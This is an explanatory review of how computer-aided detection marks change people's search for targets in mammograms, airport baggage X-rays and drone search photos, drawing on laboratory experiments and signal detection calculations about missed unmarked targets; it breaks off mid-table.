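# Missed targets that computer-aided detection did not mark, in mammograms, baggage X-rays and drone search imagery

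## How computer marks are used in searching images

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places in an image where a target may be, for a person to judge. Radiologists use it to look for cancers in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), airport screeners use it to look for explosives in X-rays of bags, and some search-and-rescue teams use similar software to look for missing people in drone photographs. It helps people find the targets it marks, but it may make them worse at finding the targets it doesn't mark. In a laboratory experiment that Trafton Drew and colleagues published in 2012, observers found 81% of targets when they searched unaided, but only 56% of the targets that the software left unmarked. If rescuers react to marks in the same way, they could be more likely to overlook a person the software didn't mark than if they had searched without it.

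### What the software marks

A breast screening programme X-rays large numbers of women, most of them healthy, and a reader (usually a radiologist) decides whether to recall each one for further tests. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes how readers typically worked with the CAD tools of the 2000s. The reader interpreted the mammogram as usual, then switched on the tool, looked at a digitised copy with suspicious features marked, and reconsidered if the marks pointed to something new. The marks served only to draw the reader's attention, and the reader still decided whether a marked feature looked like cancer.

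The tool they studied was the market leader at the time, with a reported sensitivity of up to 90%. Sensitivity is the share of the targets present that the software, the person or both together find. That sensitivity came with many marks, about two per case on average in one study. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so in ordinary screening nearly all of those marks fall on healthy tissue.

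At an airport checkpoint, the software draws a red frame around any area of the X-ray image that might contain explosive material. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) report in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that state-of-the-art machines frame 75–90% of bombs and give false alarms on 6–20% of bags without one. Because the frames mark only explosives, a bag with no frame may still hold a gun or a knife. The screener has to look for those without help, often within 15 seconds.

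A drone flight over a search area can return hundreds of photographs, in which a person lying in undergrowth may appear only as a speck of odd colour. The software can either mark a location within a photograph with a box, circle or arrow, or flag the photograph, which selects the whole image for someone to review. This choice greatly affects what happens to the people the software fails to detect.

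### Hits, misses and marks in the wrong place

Software and person can each be right or wrong in two ways.

| Outcome | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Marks a target that is present | Reports a target that is present |
| Miss | Leaves a target unmarked | Reports nothing although a target is present |
| False alarm | Marks something harmless | Reports a target where there is none |
| Correct rejection | Puts no mark on an image without a target | Reports nothing, and nothing is there |

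In an experiment by Huegli and colleagues, each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. Experts had placed red frames by hand to imitate a real machine. The frames marked 12 of the 16 bombs (hits) and left four unmarked (misses). Another 34 frames appeared on images with no bomb (false alarms). The remaining 334 images had neither a bomb nor a frame (correct rejections), although 32 of them contained a gun or a knife, which the simulated machine could not detect. The simulated machine was therefore right about explosives in 90% of the images, but only about one frame in four marked a bomb. About one unframed image in 85 contained a bomb.

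When the software misses a target, it may leave the image unmarked or mark something harmless instead, which is a miscue. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, built both kinds of miss into a set of 180 chest X-rays. Of the 120 that showed a lung nodule or mass, 96 had a box in the right place, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box on something else. The wrong boxes were on features that people commonly mistake for disease, such as overlapping ribs or the shadow of a nipple. Twelve of the 60 X-rays with no nodule or mass also had a box.

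Scoring readers is more complicated than the table suggests, because most mammography studies record only whether the reader recalled the woman. A reader who recalls a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast still gets a hit. Alberdi and colleagues reviewed 5,839 reports from an earlier British experiment and found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were of this kind, with or without CAD. A miscue can therefore lead to a lucky recall, and a study that counts only recalls may understate how often readers overlooked the cancer.

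### When the person sees the marks

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates CAD as a medical device. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists the timing of the marks among the factors that can affect how well clinicians perform with CAD, along with the marks' size, shape and number, and what the user knows about the abnormalities the software can detect. Radiologists call it concurrent reading when the marks are available throughout the search, and second reading when they appear only after an unaided search. Concurrent reading tends to be faster. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies of chest scans in which it saved time but performance was slightly poorer.

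The software can also show its output only when the reader asks for it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, describes two mammography studies in which radiologists could call up heat maps and scores during an otherwise routine read.

Real programmes mix these arrangements. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which software gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 but made marks available only for scores of 8 and above, roughly 30% of examinations. Readers looked first without the marks and then with them. They could see the risk score throughout, so they had help from the software even on the first look. Two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10, and one read the rest.

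All of this is marked-image review, in which a person looks at every image and sees any software marks at some point. In flagged-only review, a person looks only at the images the software selected. In separate guidance on CAD submissions, the FDA calls the medical version computer triage and gives the example of a program that identifies normal MRI scans, which no clinician then needs to review. The studies of this approach in the 2026 review removed 20% to 70% of mammograms from human reading.

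A target in an unflagged image is a certain miss, because nobody sees the image. There is no psychology in this, and no amount of care on the reviewer's part will change it. In marked-image review, the person could still find the target. Suppose that the software picks out a share *f* of the targets, and that the person goes on to find a share *h* of those. Then:

- flagged-only review finds *f* × *h* of all targets, which can never exceed *f*;
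- marked-image review finds *f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *u*, where *u* is the share of unmarked targets that the person finds.

The 2012 experiment raises a worry about *u*, namely that working with marks pushes it below what people would manage unaided. But a reduced *u* is still better than zero. If software picks out 75 targets in 100 and people behave as they did in that experiment, then unaided searchers would find about 20 of the other 25, people who see the marks would find 14, and people who review only flagged images would find none. (Flagged-only review may still be worth having if there are too many images for anyone to look at, but then the comparison is with images that would otherwise go unseen.)

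Researchers can count the targets missed by reviewing only flagged images if someone also reads the discarded ones. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women did this. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a strategy that treated examinations the software rated low-risk as normal and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. According to the summary from France's Institut national du cancer, standard double reading ran in parallel, so radiologists had a chance to find cancers in the discarded mammograms.

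Instead of asking the screener to judge each red frame on the screen, an airport checkpoint can send every framed bag straight to a further search, by hand or with a test for traces of explosive. The screener still has to notice any bomb that the computer does not frame.

### Acting on a mark, and acting on its absence

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on the software's alarms, from reliance, which is acting as if nothing is there when it gives no alarm. A writer using a spell-checker complies when she sees a red line under "recieve" and corrects it. She relies on the spell-checker when she skims a sentence because it has no red line, and so sends off "form" where she meant "from". The spell-checker can also produce a miscue if it underlines a correctly spelled surname in the same sentence as the unmarked "form". The writer checks the surname, sees that it is fine and moves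 on without noticing "form".

Skill may not protect people from the effects of missed marks. Alberdi and colleagues cite an experiment by Galletta and colleagues (2005) with real spelling and grammar software, in which errors the software failed to mark were more likely to harm the performance of people with strong verbal skills than of people with weaker skills. One plausible reason is that people with strong skills would have caught more of those errors without the software.

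Neither compliance nor reliance is a mistake in itself. Most unframed bags contain no bomb, so screeners are usually right to clear them. Huegli and colleagues measured compliance as the proportion of "target present" answers on images with an alarm, and reliance as the proportion of "target absent" answers on images without one. Both measures are useful for describing what people did, but the reliance measure doesn't show whether the missing frame influenced their answer. If a screener clears an unframed bag that holds a bomb, her answer counts as reliance even if she would have missed the bomb anyway.

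### Why the comparison needs people who search unaided

When people miss a target that the software did not mark, the missing mark may not be the cause, because the targets that software misses are often hard for people as well. A faint cancer in dense tissue, for example, can be difficult for both to detect. Alberdi and colleagues found a strong correlation between readers' errors and the software's. In one of their experiments, readers saw no computer marks on a set of mammograms that included an unusually large number of cancers the software had missed. They recalled 73% of the women with cancer overall, but only 54% of those whose mammograms the software would have left unmarked. Because the readers saw no marks, the software could not have caused the lower rate.

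If those readers had been using the software, people could easily have blamed it for the whole gap. A fair test compares how many of the same unmarked targets people find with the software and without it, using unaided searches of the same images as the control. The FDA similarly recommends that studies generally compare clinicians who use CAD with clinicians who do not, on the same cases or at least on cases from the same population. Its guidance also advises against filling a test with cases chosen for how the software performs on them. This advice makes sense for estimating average benefit, but a study of unmarked targets may have to choose cases that way because good software leaves few targets unmarked.

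In a second-reading arrangement, the first look may not be a fair substitute for an unaided control, though it requires no extra session. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who know that marks are coming may let a doubtful case pass at first, expecting the software to catch it. The software would then already have affected their accuracy before the marks appear, and comparing that accuracy with their final answers would hide part of the harm.

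The control also has to match how often targets appear, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Radiologists face the same problem, and *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on CAD and rare targets, cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20–40% of cancers.

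Matsumoto and colleagues had the same three radiologists read the same 180 chest X-rays with and without the software's boxes. On the 12 films whose nodule had no box, one radiologist judged eight correctly without the software and only two with it. The other two did slightly better with the software, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. All three read the films with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so memory of the films may have improved their results without the software. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks and a randomised order. I would not expect memory to account for the difference between eight and two, but three readers and 12 films are far too few to tell which reader's result is typical.

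## Why marks could help with some targets and hurt with others

As before, *h* and *u* are the shares of marked and unmarked targets that people find. If software marks a share *f* of the targets, people reviewing the marked images find *f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *u* of all targets. The software raises overall sensitivity if this share is higher than *a*, the share that people find unaided.

In the 2012 experiment by Drew and colleagues, simulated software marked 75% of the targets. Observers found 97% of the marked targets and 56% of the unmarked ones, for a total of 87% (0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.56). Unaided observers found 81%, so the marks helped overall. If people had found the unmarked targets as often as they did unaided, the total would have been 93%, so the drop on unmarked targets eliminated about half of the possible gain. People who reviewed only flagged images would have found 73%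 (0.75 × 0.97), which is worse than having no software.

### How good the software has to be

With these rates, a mark raises a target's chance of being found by 16 percentage points (from 81% to 97%), and a missing mark lowers it by 25 points (from 81% to 56%). The gains and losses cancel when 16 × *f* = 25 × (1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 25/41, or about 61%. Software that marks a smaller share of targets than that would make people find fewer targets overall. In general, the break-even share is (*a* − *u*) / (*h* − *u*).

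In flagged-only review, a target that the software misses loses its whole 81% chance. The break-even point is then 81/97, or about 84%.

This calculation holds *h* and *u* fixed while *f* changes, which may be wrong. People who rarely see the software fail might search unmarked images less carefully, so *u* could fall as the software improves. This harm is limited because *u* can't go below zero, and at zero marked-image review finds exactly as many targets as flagged-only review. If people still found 97% of marked targets, marked-image review would therefore beat unaided search whenever the software marked more than 84% of targets, even if people found none of the unmarked ones.

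A reader may dismiss a correct mark when the marks around it are obviously false, as *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes. Developers often raise software's sensitivity by accepting more false marks, so a higher *f* may come with a lower *h*. The formula also leaves out false alarms and the time people spend checking them.

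### When software and people miss the same targets

In the calculation so far, marked and unmarked targets are equally hard to find unaided, but the targets that real software misses are often harder.

The table shows why this matters. In every row the software marks 75% of targets, people find 81% unaided, they find 97% of the marked targets, and a missing mark lowers their chance of finding a target by 25 points. The rows differ only in which targets people would have found without help. (The figures in the second and third rows are invented.)

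| Targets that people tend to find unaided | Found unaided, of those the software marks | Found unaided, of those it misses | Total found with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to what the software finds | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Mostly the same ones the software finds | 90% | 54% | 80% |
| Mostly the ones the software misses | 75% | 99% | 91% |

When software and people tend to miss the same targets, as in the second row, most marks point to targets that people would have found anyway. The small gain from the marks is then outweighed by the loss on unmarked targets. A fall of 25 points from 54% is severe, however. If people instead lost the same proportion as in the 2012 experiment, they would find 37% of the unmarked targets and 82% overall, which is barely better than unaided search. Flagged-only review would find 73% in all three cases.

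Alberdi and colleagues conclude that raising a tool's average sensitivity may not be the best way to improve it. Developers could instead tune the software to mark the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, and accept lower sensitivity for the kinds they seldom miss. This might also reduce the number of false marks. But the unmarked targets would then be mostly ones that people can find by themselves, so people who came to rely on the marks would miss more targets that they would otherwise have found. In the third row, a reader who stopped looking for unmarked targets would find 73% of targets instead of 91%.

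### How marks could change a search

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain why people would find fewer unmarked targets when they use computer-aided detection, and more than one may be at work in the same person.

One possible explanation is that marks capture attention, so people look at the marked places first and may have less time or attention for the rest of the image. If this were the main cause, people should do worst when the marks are in the wrong places and no worse than usual when an image has no marks. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found that when CAD missed a cancer, readers using it did worse than unaided readers whether it had marked other places or nothing, but the gap was larger when it had marked nothing. Attention capture can't explain that larger gap, although misplaced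 marks may have done more harm than the results show, because some readers may have recalled a patient with cancer because of a mark in the wrong place.

Paying more attention to suspicious areas isn't necessarily harmful either. In an eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. One would hope for this result if the software marks most cancers. To find out whether the shift in attention also makes radiologists miss more of the unmarked cancers, researchers have to count those cancers separately.

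False marks can use up time even if the person doesn't trust them. Radiologists often want to work out why the software marked a feature before they dismiss it. If a rescuer has ten seconds per drone frame and spends six ruling out a rock the software marked, she has four left for the rest of the frame. She may then miss someone she would otherwise have seen, even though she didn't rely on the software.

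People may also stop searching too early. Someone who has checked every mark may feel that the job is done, and someone who sees no marks may give the image only a quick look. Eye tracking can help distinguish this from capture. If people look at the marks first but then search the rest of the image as thoroughly as unaided searchers do, the marks have changed only the order of the search. If people stop early, they will leave parts of the image unexamined, and the targets they miss should mostly be in those parts. Requiring them to search longer should then help them find some of those targets.

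Longer searches would help much less if people see the target but dismiss it. A reader might notice an ambiguous shadow, see that the software has not marked it, and feel reassured, as some readers in the 2004 experiments seem to have done. If this happens, eye tracking should show that the reader looked at the missed target, perhaps for some time. Researchers could also ask readers to record every suspicious feature before the marks appear, then count how many the readers withdraw afterwards.

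The manufacturer's labelling warned readers against dropping a finding because the tool had not marked it. Readers may find this warning hard to follow, because marks seem to affect how they interpret features as well as which ones they notice. Alberdi and colleagues compared readings of the same mammograms with and without CAD, and found that readers treated many lesions as more suspicious when the software had marked them, even though they had also considered those lesions without CAD. If readers count a mark as evidence for cancer, they probably sometimes count a missing mark as evidence against it.

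The harm could begin before any marks appear, if people search less carefully because they expect help. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues tested this with 52 non-experts in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019). Each person searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer), with and without CAD. With CAD, they searched each image unaided before the marks appeared. Eye tracking of 48 of them showed that they covered significantly less of the image in this first search than when searching without CAD.

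But they did not find significantly fewer of the unmarked targets. Perhaps the second look made up for the less thorough first one, or the loss was too small for the experiment to detect. The study shows that expecting help can change how people search, but it gives little evidence that this alone causes many misses.

A remedy for one mechanism may do nothing for another. Hiding the marks until the reader has finished a first search should reduce capture, but it won't help if readers search less carefully because they know the marks will follow. Alberdi and colleagues consider also requiring the reader to log a provisional decision before seeing the marks, but they warn that this extra step could increase time pressure and so make an incomplete search more likely.

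### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists had studied similar errors in aviation before researchers found them in mammography. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues introduced the term automation bias for errors that pilots made with automated aids in a simulated flight. Skitka and colleagues then found the same kinds of error among students doing simulated monitoring tasks. They told the students that the aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. Many students still followed the aid when the other instruments contradicted it.

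These researchers distinguished errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong alarm, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alarm came. Missing a target because the software did not mark it is an error of omission. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a mammogram reader is in a more difficult position than the students in Skitka's study, because she has no fully reliable instrument to check. She has only the films and the software's marks, and both can leave her uncertain.

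Complacency is a vaguer term, usually describing a feeling that all is well and a failure to examine the raw information carefully enough. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which earlier work had usually treated separately, and proposed a single model based on attention. In their account, complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits a baggage screener quite well, since she has to look for guns and knives without the software's help. It seems to fit less well for a radiologist who is looking at one set of films for one disease.

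Some researchers dislike the word complacency because it blames the person. Moray argues that the tool's design is often at fault. Wickens and Dixon argue that people may know an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it, because this leaves them more attention for other tasks.

### When relying on a missing mark is reasonable

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. On this view, how people respond to a warning system should depend partly on what is best for them to do given the odds and the stakes. If the software is any good, a missing mark is evidence that no target is present, and ignoring it discards useful information.

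Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, use the rule to calculate the chance that an alarm is correct from the hit rate, the false alarm rate and how common targets are. For a missing alarm, it gives:

odds of a target after no alarm = odds before × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of target-free images on which the software gives a false alarm. In the baggage experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the frames missed 25% of the bombs, and 91% of the images without a bomb had no frame. A missing frame therefore multiplied the odds of a bomb by 0.25/0.91, or about 0.28, which lowered the chance from one in 24 to one in 85.

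False alarms weaken this evidence. Suppose that a CAD tool puts at least one mark on 90% of mammograms with cancer and on 70% of those without. (In the British trial that preceded the 2004 experiments, the tool left only 23–41% of the healthy cases unmarked.) The absence of marks then divides the odds of cancer by three, whereas the presence of marks multiplies them by only 1.3. This fits the suggestion by Alberdi and colleagues that readers may learn more from missing marks than from marks. If the tool marked only 10% of healthy mammograms, the absence of marks would divide the odds by nine, and their presence would multiply the odds by nine.

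A sensible searcher should lower her threshold for reporting something as suspicious when there is an alarm and raise it when there isn't. This follows from signal detection theory, which *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies to this kind of software.

Suppose a searcher finds 81% of targets unaided and the software marks 75%. Each gives false alarms on 10% of target-free images, and their errors are unrelated. In the standard version of the theory, the evidence she gets from an image follows a bell curve. Given her hit and false alarm rates, the curves for images with and without a target are 2.16 standard deviations apart. A missing mark should then raise her threshold for reporting a target by ln(0.90/0.25)/2.16, or 0.59 standard deviations. Her chance of finding an unmarked target falls from 81% to 61%, and her chance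 of finding a marked one rises to 96%.

Overall she finds 88% of targets, and her false alarm rate falls from 10% to 6%. She uses the marks as well as anyone could, yet she misses many more of the unmarked targets than before. The results are close to the 97% and 56% in the 2012 experiment, though the false alarm rates here are invented and the match may be partly luck. If her own false alarm rate were 5%, she would find 64% of the unmarked targets, and if it were 20%, she would find 55%. A fall from 81% to 56% therefore does not by itself show that people searched carelessly.

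A higher threshold should also reduce false alarms on unmarked images, from 10% to 3% in this example. In the 2004 experiments, readers with CAD did recall fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms had no marks. But a hurried search could have the same effect, because someone who spends less time looking also notices fewer harmless shadows.

Alberdi and colleagues call this kind of behaviour normative reliance. They note that a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women, so readers who recall more women because of marks have a reason to be stricter about recalling the others. On this view, a rule to ignore missing marks altogether would make readers' decisions slightly worse on average. The rule may still be a good one if readers tend to give missing marks too much weight, but they might be unable to follow it because some of their reactions may be involuntary.

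There is less reason to rely on the software when it misses the same targets that people miss. Suppose it marks 75% of all targets but only 30% of the faint ones, with false alarms on 10% of faint but harmless features. A missing mark on a faint feature should then multiply the odds of a target by 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, instead of the 0.28 implied by the 75% rate. A reader who knows only that the software is good on average will give the missing mark far too much weight in doubtful cases, where she is most likely to want help.

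Readers can also rely too much on the marks even when they correctly judge how likely an unmarked image is to contain a target. Suppose a more careful search raised the chance of finding each of the four unframed bombs in the baggage experiment from 56% to 81%. Readers would then find one more bomb on average. At five extra seconds for each of the 338 unframed images, this would take an extra 28 minutes, which is clearly worth it. Real bombs are far rarer, so finding each additional one would take much longer, and the delay to passengers would start to matter. In medicine, Alberdi and colleagues warn that a tool could reduce risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

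When a large set of images contains a single target, the odds for each image can make the unmarked images seem less worth searching than they are. Suppose a lost person appears in exactly one of 1,000 drone frames, and the software marks 75% of targets and gives false alarms on 10% of empty frames. About 900 frames will have no mark. There is a 25% chance that the person is in one of them, even though the chance for each frame is only about one in 3,600.

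## Laboratory experiments with untrained searchers

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses which targets the software marks, so the unmarked targets need not be harder to see than the marked ones. If people who are shown the marks then find fewer of the unmarked targets than people who search without the software, the difficulty of the targets can't be the reason.

### Letters hidden in noise

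Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe ran two experiments in 2012 with 47 untrained observers. Each observer looked for a letter T among letter Ls on a cloudy grey texture while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For some observers, simulated detection software marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls. The others searched without marks.

In the first experiment the letters were hard to spot, so marks helped mainly by showing people where to look. The earlier calculations used this experiment's results: people found 81% of targets unaided but, when given marks, only 56% of the targets left unmarked. Eye tracking helps to explain the drop. Observers with marks examined less of the display and were more likely never to look at an unmarked target, although they did not spend less time searching overall.

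So the aided observers don't seem to have given up early. They probably spent more of their time on the marked letters and less on the rest of the display than unaided observers did. A minimum viewing time would do little about this, because they already searched for as long as the unaided observers. A stricter threshold for reporting a target could produce a fall of about the same size, as calculated earlier, but it can't be the whole explanation here because it can't account for missed targets that observers never looked at.

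In the second experiment the letters were easy to see but hard to tell apart, so the marks helped to identify a target rather than to locate it. Observers with marks again looked at less of the display, but this time they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets than observers without marks. The marks also gave no significant benefit.

The contrast suggests that marks do most harm when people have to discover where the possible targets are. A searcher who skips the background may miss a target hidden in noise, but if every letter is visible at a glance, she can skip the background safely because she sees which letters she still has to check. Alternatively, the marks were of little use in the second experiment, so observers may have paid too little attention to them to be affected when one was missing. With about two dozen observers in each experiment, a modest effect could also have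 gone undetected.

In 2020 Drew and two other colleagues returned to the letter task and varied how often a target appeared. Incorrect output from the software did more harm when only 10% of displays contained a target than when targets were common. The harm was smaller when people had to click on a location to see the software's output for it.

### Planted cancers in real mammograms

Kunar, Watson and colleagues at the University of Warwick used more realistic images in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017). They took mammograms of healthy breasts from a public database and pasted images of real masses into some of them. They ran five experiments, each with 24 people, mostly in their early twenties. After a short training session, participants judged whether each image contained a mass.

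Three of the experiments simulated CAD with a red box that appeared with the image. The box surrounded 60% of the cancers. Another 20% were on images where the box was elsewhere on the breast, and the last 20% were on images with no box. About a quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

The table shows the share of cancers that people missed. In the "rare" columns, 2% of images contained a cancer, and in the "common" columns, half the images contained a mass. In the first two columns, participants searched for a single cancer they had learned to recognise. In the other two, the mass could be any of four cancers or four benign masses.

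| | One familiar cancer, rare | One familiar cancer, common | Several kinds of mass, rare | Several kinds of mass, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 10.2% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Box elsewhere | 14.8% | 2.5% | 24.4% | 24.8% |
| No box on the image | 25.8% | 1.7% | 16.3% | 13.5% |

When a single familiar cancer was rare, people using the software missed 25.8% of the cancers on images with no box, while people who never had the software missed 10.2%. The difference was statistically significant and large enough to cancel the benefit of the correct boxes, since people with the software missed about 11.5% of all the cancers.

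But the unaided figures come from a separate, much shorter experiment. Unaided participants judged 1,000 images in the rare condition, while those with boxes judged 5,000 over five sessions. Bored or tired people might miss more cancers with or without software. If the participants had simply become stricter about images with no box, their false alarms on those images should have fallen. They rose instead, from 0.2% to 2.0%, and people also took less time to clear an image, about 0.67 seconds instead of 0.93. This looks like hurried searching, but it is unclear from the results whether the missing boxes or the long sessions caused it.

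In this task people missed fewer cancers with a miscue (14.8%) than with no box (25.8%). Lucky answers prompted by the box can explain very little of the difference, because people reported a cancer on only 2.8% of the healthy images with a box. The box may have kept people looking slightly longer, since they took 0.75 seconds to clear a healthy image with a box and 0.67 seconds to clear one without.

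When people searched for several kinds of mass, the order reversed, and they missed the most cancers when the box was in the wrong place. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people can hold only a few kinds of target in mind at once, so they rely more on the box when they have many to look for. They also conclude that both misplaced and missing boxes led to more misses than having no software. The third column of the table doesn't support this for missing boxes, because people missed 16.3% of the cancers when the box was missing and 20.0% when they had no software.

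Comparing the two groups is difficult because participants with the software were much more willing to report a mass. On healthy images with no box, their false alarm rate was 32%, against 13% for the unaided group, so some of their hits must have been guesses. One way to correct for guessing is to assume that participants who overlooked a cancer still answered "present" as often as they did on healthy images of the same type. On that assumption, unaided participants overlooked 23% of the cancers, while participants with the software overlooked 24% on images with no box and 46% on images with a misplaced box. This suggests that misplaced boxes did serious harm, while missing boxes did none.

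Signal detection theory treats the extra "present" answers differently, as the result of a lower threshold, and gives a less comforting answer. In its terms, the gap between the curves for healthy and cancerous images was about 2.0 standard deviations for unaided participants and 1.4 for the others on images with no box. That would mean that people with the software had become worse at telling the two apart. (Both calculations use group averages, so they are rough.)

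In the last experiment, new participants did only the common-mass task, without thousands of mostly healthy images in other sessions. They missed 14.6% of the cancers on images with no box and 17.7% of those on images with a misplaced box, compared with 8.5% for unaided participants in the earlier experiment. They gave false alarms on 7% of healthy images with no box, compared with 27% for the previous group in the same task. Either the long sessions had changed how the previous group answered, or groups of 24 can differ a great deal by chance. Either possibility makes comparisons between the experiments less reliable.

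In this last experiment, participants who missed targets on images with no box seem to have been relying on the aid fairly sensibly. They had fewer false alarms than the unaided group (7% against 11%), and the gap between the curves was almost the same, at about 2.5 standard deviations against 2.6. They seem to have become slightly stricter about images with no box without becoming much worse at judging them. Given how often the boxes were right, the best threshold according to the theory was even stricter than the one they used.

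The boxes may also have affected how people judged a mass once they had found it. Participants who reported a mass then said whether it was cancerous or benign. In the fourth experiment, they correctly classified 74% of the cancers they reported on images with no box, but 60% when the box was elsewhere on the image. People might take a mass outside the box to be harmless because the software had not marked it. But the participants never pointed to what they had seen, so some may have been classifying the healthy tissue inside the box.

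### Showing the marks later, or only on request

One possible remedy for attention capture is to show the marks only after a first search. In the 2019 experiment described earlier, Du-Crow and colleagues found that this first search was less thorough, but they did not find that people missed significantly more of the unmarked targets.

That study has a better control than the Warwick experiments, because the same 52 people searched for the same targets with and without marks. The marks clearly helped people find the targets they indicated. For unmarked targets, the difference between the two conditions was only about 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so a large loss is unlikely but a small one is possible. Coverage fell by about 0.8 standard deviations. People can evidently search much less in a first look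 without missing many more targets, at least if they get a second look.

In 2022 the Warwick laboratory compared marks that appeared with the image and marks that appeared only after the participant gave a first answer. Twenty students judged 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement, with a planted cancer in 10% of them. They missed 29% of the cancers when the marks appeared with the image and 21% when the marks appeared later, with no significant difference in false alarms.

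The gain came from images with a misplaced box. The delay made no significant difference when there was no box, so the experiment gives little reason to think that delaying the boxes helps people find targets in images with no box. Students also missed more of the correctly boxed cancers when the boxes came later (11%) than when they came at once (6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

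The students also did not search again very carefully when the boxes appeared. Their first answer took about 1.3 seconds on average, and their second took only 0.5 seconds. Some may have seen a misplaced box, assumed that the software had found something they had missed, and changed their answer to "present" without seeing the cancer. This should also have raised false alarms on healthy images with a box, but false alarms were no more common than when the boxes appeared from the start, so lucky answers may not explain the whole gain. Asking the students to click on the cancer would have shown whether they had found it.

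A companion experiment let students choose, after their first answer, whether to see the software's output. They chose to see it on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer (40%) than when there wasn't (35%). Overall, they missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

Most of the extra misses were cancers that the software would have boxed if the student had asked. Misses of unmarked cancers did not differ significantly. Showing marks only on request therefore removed much of the software's benefit without clearly reducing its harm. This was a worse result than Drew and his colleagues got with letters in 2020. Participants in that study earned points for good answers, which gave them more reason to consult the software.

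These results need some caution because many of the students were not really searching. The researchers discarded about one answer in seven from the on-request experiment, nearly always because it came within 0.2 seconds of the image appearing. They asked participants in the delayed-marks experiment to take more time, and the problem largely disappeared. Neither experiment included people who never had the software, so the results show which arrangement was better but not whether either was better than unaided search.

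### Warning people about the software's errors

Warnings cost almost nothing to give. In 2023, the Warwick laboratory ran three experiments, each with 40 students, to test whether they work. In each experiment, half the students read about the benefits of the boxes that marked possible targets, and the other half read about their drawbacks.

The first experiment warned participants that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This warning had no significant effect on misses or false alarms. In the second experiment, one group of students read a much stronger warning that people relied on the boxes and failed to search properly, that the boxes were often wrong, and that students should ignore them. This group missed significantly fewer of the cancers that lay outside a misplaced box and gave fewer false alarms when a healthy image had a box. They still found as many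 of the correctly boxed cancers as the other group.

That success is odd, because students who had ignored the boxes completely would have lost the benefit of the correct ones. The instruction seems to have weakened the boxes' influence without removing it. The warned students didn't search longer either, averaging 1.6 seconds per image compared with 1.7 for the others.

Even the strong warning did not significantly change how often searchers missed cancers on images with no box. The evidence that it reduced misses when boxes were misplaced was weak. The researchers calculated that the results were only about twice as likely if the warning worked as if it did not. The comparison group had read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, so some of the difference may come from this encouragement, not the warning. A group given neutral instructions would have separated the two effects.

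In both of these experiments, half the images contained a mass. When the researchers tested the strong warning again with cancers in 10% of images, the condition closest to real screening, it still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses.

### Messages about the whole image

A box draws the eye to a place and tells the viewer that the software suspects a target. *The message matters* separates these two effects by replacing the box with a written message beside the mammogram, which gave no location and so could not draw attention to one part of the breast. If boxes caused misses only by capturing attention, people shown the message should have missed the cancers that the software failed to detect no more often than those it detected.

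Each of the 152 participants took part in one of four versions of the experiment and judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a planted cancer. The simulated software detected 20 of the 30 cancers and gave false alarms on 90 of the 270 healthy images.

| Version | Message when the software suspected cancer | Message when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
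| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

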